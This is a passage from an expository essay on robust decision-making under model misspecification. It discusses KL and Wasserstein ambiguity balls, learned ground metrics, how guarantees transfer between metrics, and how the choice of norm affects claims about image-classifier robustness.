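Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, argue that how serious a model's error is depends on the model's use. Suppose a quantity follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and a statistician models it as normal with the correct mean and variance. The error is harmless for estimating the mean, but the model gives the interval from 0 to 0.5 a probability of 15%, when the correct figure is 39%.

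*Contextuality of Misspecification and Data-Dependent Losses* (Grünwald, 2016) makes the same point about predictions. With enough data, a standard regression model that wrongly assumes normal errors can still find the predictions with the lowest squared error in its class. For absolute error, the best prediction is the median, which the model may miss. In the exponential example, the model would predict 1 instead of 0.69, which raises the expected absolute error by about 6%.

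Watson and Holmes test a decision by putting a KL ball around the agent's belief about only those quantities that affect the loss, then finding the worst case in the ball for each action. They choose KL divergence partly because relabelling doesn't change it. They also prove that, within a standard class of divergences, only KL gives the same worst-case belief whether the agent processes its data all at once or in two batches.

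Watson and Holmes give a fictitious example of a choice between funding a vaccine and keeping the current treatment. The current treatment has a slightly lower expected loss, but its possible losses vary more. Even in very small KL balls, the vaccine has the lower worst-case expected loss. Watson and Holmes then reweighted the model's simulated outcomes at random instead of in the least favourable way, and the vaccine was never more likely than the current treatment to be the better choice. The decision is therefore fragile under the first test but stable under the second, although both use the same model and losses.

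Their other example concerns when to start breast cancer screening and how often to repeat it. The best schedules have such similar expected losses that small changes to the model alter which one is best, but hardly alter the loss from choosing any of them. Since the loss is robust here but the choice of schedule isn't, anyone claiming robustness also has to specify what is supposed to stay the same.

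Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, welcome the focus on decisions but doubt that KL balls are suitable. They mainly object that a ball of fixed radius may give a false impression of robustness when there is a lot of data. For example, suppose an agent's belief about a coin's bias is approximately normal. A KL ball of radius 0.02 lets the mean move by up to 0.2 standard deviations, which is 0.003 after 300 heads in 1,000 tosses and 0.0003 after 30,000 heads in 100,000. If a faulty recorder turns one toss in a hundred from tails into heads, the estimate is off by 0.01 in both cases, because this error does not shrink as data accumulate.

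Robert and Rousseau also question the argument from batches of data, because the worst-case belief depends on the action under evaluation and only makes sense once all the data are available. They find the radius of a KL ball too abstract to set by intuition, and Watson and Holmes themselves call its calibration an open problem.

Every distance based on the loss has a further problem. Robert and Rousseau recall a remark by the statistician Herman Rubin that Bayesian decisions depend only on the product of prior, likelihood and loss. Doubling every action's loss for cubes below 1 cm has the same effect on the ranking of actions as doubling the odds that a cube is that small. An agent that is unsure of its losses therefore cannot use them as a fixed standard for measuring errors in its beliefs.

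### Learning the ground metric

*Data-driven Optimal Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017) proposed learning an ambiguity set's transport cost from the training data. Later methods for learning a ground metric differ mainly in what they use as evidence of closeness.

*Global Ground Metric Learning with Applications to scRNA data* (Kühn and Schaub, 2025) uses class labels to learn a distance between cells. Each patient is represented by a distribution of cells, and each cell by the activity of its genes. The method adjusts the distance between cells until patients with the same disease are closer to each other, in Wasserstein distance, than to patients with other diseases. In a synthetic test where the classes differed along only one of two axes, the method found that axis and separated the classes, while Euclidean distance failed to separate them.

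The method explicitly assumes that distributions from the same class are closer than distributions from different classes. This makes sense for someone who wants to distinguish diseases. But the labels reflect the analyst's judgement about which differences matter, and if the analyst had labelled the same patients by age, the method could have learned a different metric from the same cells.

Naumann, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport*, learn from observed changes. Given pairs of points before and after a change, they compute the matrix Σ, the average of (x − y)(x − y)ᵀ over the pairs, and replace Euclidean distance with

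d(x, y) = √( (x − y)ᵀ (I + ηΣ)⁻¹ (x − y) )

This shortens distances in directions in which points have moved before. Suppose past changes to a sensor's readings had a mean square of 3 in temperature and left pressure unchanged. With η = 1, distances along the temperature axis halve and those along the pressure axis stay the same. With η = 5, temperature distances fall to a quarter of their original length. An agent using a Wasserstein ball of fixed radius would then guard against larger errors of the kind it has already seen.

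Naumann and colleagues tested the method on data where the correct pairing was known, including hourly air-quality readings from an Italian city, and found that it recovered the true changes better than Euclidean distance. The method assumes that future changes will resemble past ones. The analyst also has to set η, by testing values on held-out data or by deciding how much to trust the observed changes.

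*Unsupervised* methods need neither labels nor pairs. *Unsupervised Ground Metric Learning* (Auffenberg, Bresch and colleagues, 2025) studies an approach that derives distances between samples from distances between features, and vice versa, and looks for a combination in which the two agree. It shows that several rules could link the two sets, including optimal transport and a generalisation of Euclidean distance. The analyst still has to choose a rule, as well as the list of features.

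Learning a metric also tends to preserve the coordinates it starts from. The metrics that Kühn and Schaub learn in their experiments, and the basic version of Naumann and colleagues' metric, both amount to Euclidean distance after a linear change of coordinates. If each observation is a single number, a linear change only alters the unit, so an analyst who records cubes by edge length cannot learn the volume metric this way, whatever the data. Naumann and colleagues also give a nonlinear version, but it requires the analyst to choose a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two points are.

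Theorems that give the radius of a Wasserstein ball usually assume that the metric is fixed in advance. If an agent uses the same sample to choose the metric and to centre the ball, it needs a new theorem to get a guarantee. Alternatively, it can set aside part of the sample for learning the metric and use the rest to centre the ball.

### Requiring a result to hold under several metrics

An agent that cannot choose between two metrics could accept only conclusions that hold under both. It doesn't always have to prove each conclusion twice. Let d and e be two ground metrics, and suppose there are positive constants c and C such that, for all outcomes x and y,

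c·d(x, y) ≤ e(x, y) ≤ C·d(x, y)

Write W_d and W_e for the corresponding order-1 Wasserstein distances.

1. The cost of any transport plan under e is between c and C times its cost under d.
2. Taking the cheapest plan under each metric gives c·W_d ≤ W_e ≤ C·W_d.
3. Around any belief, the e-ball of radius cR therefore lies inside the d-ball of radius R, which lies inside the e-ball of radius CR.

If an action's expected loss is at most $5 throughout the d-ball of radius R, the same guarantee holds throughout the e-ball of radius cR.

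For cubes with edges between 1 and 2 cm, the volume distance in cm³ is between 3 and 12 times the edge distance in cm. A guarantee for edge errors of up to 0.1 cm therefore covers volume errors of up to 0.3 cm³, but a guarantee for volume errors of up to 0.3 cm³ covers edge errors of only up to 0.025 cm.

In van Fraassen's factory, where edges can be anywhere from 0 to 2 cm, the rule works in only one direction. The volume distance is never more than 12 times the edge distance, but the ratio between them falls towards 0 for small cubes. For edges of 0.01 and 0.02 cm it is 0.0007. No positive constant c keeps the volume distance at least c times the edge distance for every pair, so a guarantee for edge errors can't be converted into one for volume errors at a fixed rate.

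A weaker rule still applies. The difference between two cubes' edge lengths is at most the cube root of the difference between their volumes, and the same bound holds between the edge-based and volume-based Wasserstein distances. A guarantee for edge errors of 0.1 cm therefore covers volume errors of 0.001 cm³, and one for edge errors of 0.01 cm covers volume errors of 0.000001 cm³. If cubes can be any size, a guarantee for volume errors may cover no edge errors at all, because every ball in the order-1 edge-based Wasserstein distance contains beliefs with arbitrarily large expected volumes.

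Requiring agreement also makes the agent more cautious. In the earlier example of a buyer and a seller, the edge and volume balls led to opposite decisions, so an agent that requires a trade to be acceptable under both balls would refuse both trades. It would also have to justify its list of metrics, since adding a strange enough metric could block almost any trade.

### Image classifiers and the choice of norm

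Image classifiers provide a practical test of whether robustness in one metric carries over to another. A classifier is robust at an image if no change to the image below a certain size alters its answer. Researchers measure that size with several norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one number in the image, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

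Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, contains 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. In one test, *S2O* (2026) uses radii of 8/255 (about 0.031) for ℓ∞, 1.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. Each of these norms is at most a constant multiple of each of the others, so the transfer rule applies and gives the following radii.

| Guarantee | ℓ∞ errors covered | ℓ2 errors covered | ℓ1 errors covered |
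|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, radius 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| ℓ2, radius 1.5 | 0.027 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| ℓ1, radius 12 | 0.004 | 0.22 | 12 |

The ℓ∞ guarantee covers ℓ2 errors only up to about a fiftieth of the ℓ2 radius used in the test, and ℓ1 errors only up to about a four-hundredth of the ℓ1 radius. A classifier might resist larger errors, but the guarantee does not ensure this.

The choice of norm can change which of two classifiers is more robust. The first classifies an image by the average of all its 3,072 numbers, and that average is 0.1 from the threshold. The second uses only one of the numbers, which is 0.5 from its threshold. In ℓ∞, the smallest change that alters the output is 0.1 for the first classifier and 0.5 for the second, so the second is more robust. In ℓ2 the smallest changes are 5.5 and 0.5, and in ℓ1 they are 307 and 0.5, so the first is far more robust in both of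 these norms.

Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh found in 2019 that training a classifier against one kind of change doesn't guarantee robustness to others and can even make it more vulnerable to them. They proved that, in a simple statistical model, some trade-off between robustness to different kinds of change is unavoidable. When they trained classifiers of handwritten digits against changes measured by three different norms at once, accuracy when tested against all three was only about 50%.

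*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) trained transformers, a newer type of network, against changes in all three norms, and still found lower accuracy on changed images than with a single norm. This was true for both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, although more training data and clearer images reduced errors.

The way researchers combine the norms also affects how robust a classifier appears. *S2O* reports *union accuracy*, the share of images that a classifier gets right under all three norms, which cannot exceed its lowest accuracy under a single norm. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" for the average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracies. A classifier that scored 60% under one norm and 0% under the other would have a union accuracy of 0% by the first definition and 30% by the second.

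### What a claim of robustness can mean

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning, includes the norm in its definition of a classifier's error and states that "the norm and the radius are part of the robustness specification". A stricter version of this view holds that a robustness claim has no meaning until someone names a metric. Suppose a buyer's decision would be wrong if the next cube had an edge of 1.5 cm instead of 1 cm. By stretching and compressing the scale, we can define a metric with the usual topology that puts these two cubes 0.001 apart, and another that puts them 1.9 apart. "The decision is robust to errors of 0.01" is then false under the first metric and may be true under the second, although the belief, the losses and the decision are the same.

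A claim of robustness to small errors needs a metric, but the speaker doesn't always have to name it. When a machinist says that a part tolerates small errors, colleagues understand this to mean errors in length of the size that the workshop's machines make. Some robustness claims need no metric. If one offer is better than another for every possible cube, it is better under every belief, so no error in the agent's belief can reverse the ranking.

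On another view, evidence can support or undermine the choice of metric. Gao and Kleywegt suggest that the distance between two outcomes can reflect how likely someone is to observe one when the other is true. The buyer could test this by measuring known cubes repeatedly. Suppose the edge readings scatter by 0.01 cm for both a 0.5 cm cube and a 2 cm cube. The scatter in volume is then 0.0075 cm³ for the small cube and 0.12 cm³ for the large one, so no single volume radius suits both. This would support the edge metric, whereas a constant scatter in volume would count against it.

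Critics can reply that such tests only cover errors that happen often enough to observe. Repeated measurements reveal little about how often a clerk will add two zeros to a figure, which is the kind of error at issue in the dispute over risk measures. This limits the evidence but doesn't make the choice of metric arbitrary, since the buyer can still reject the volume metric for ruler errors. The buyer can also use the edge metric while paying by volume, because the metric can determine which beliefs are plausible while the loss determines what each would cost.

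On the most cautious view, only topological claims deserve trust. They hold for both edge and volume, and one argument can cover many distances, as Ramani's convergence proof does. The correction to infra-Bayesianism also removed an unwanted dependence on how one measures outcomes.

A topological claim is about limits, but agents have to deal with errors of a definite size. If a payoff rises continuously from 0 to $1 million as the edge grows from 1 cm to 1.000001 cm, small enough errors in the edge hardly affect it, but no ordinary ruler is accurate enough for this to help. Ramani's finite-sample guarantees also depend on which distance the agent uses. The choice of topology is open to dispute too, as it was in the email game.
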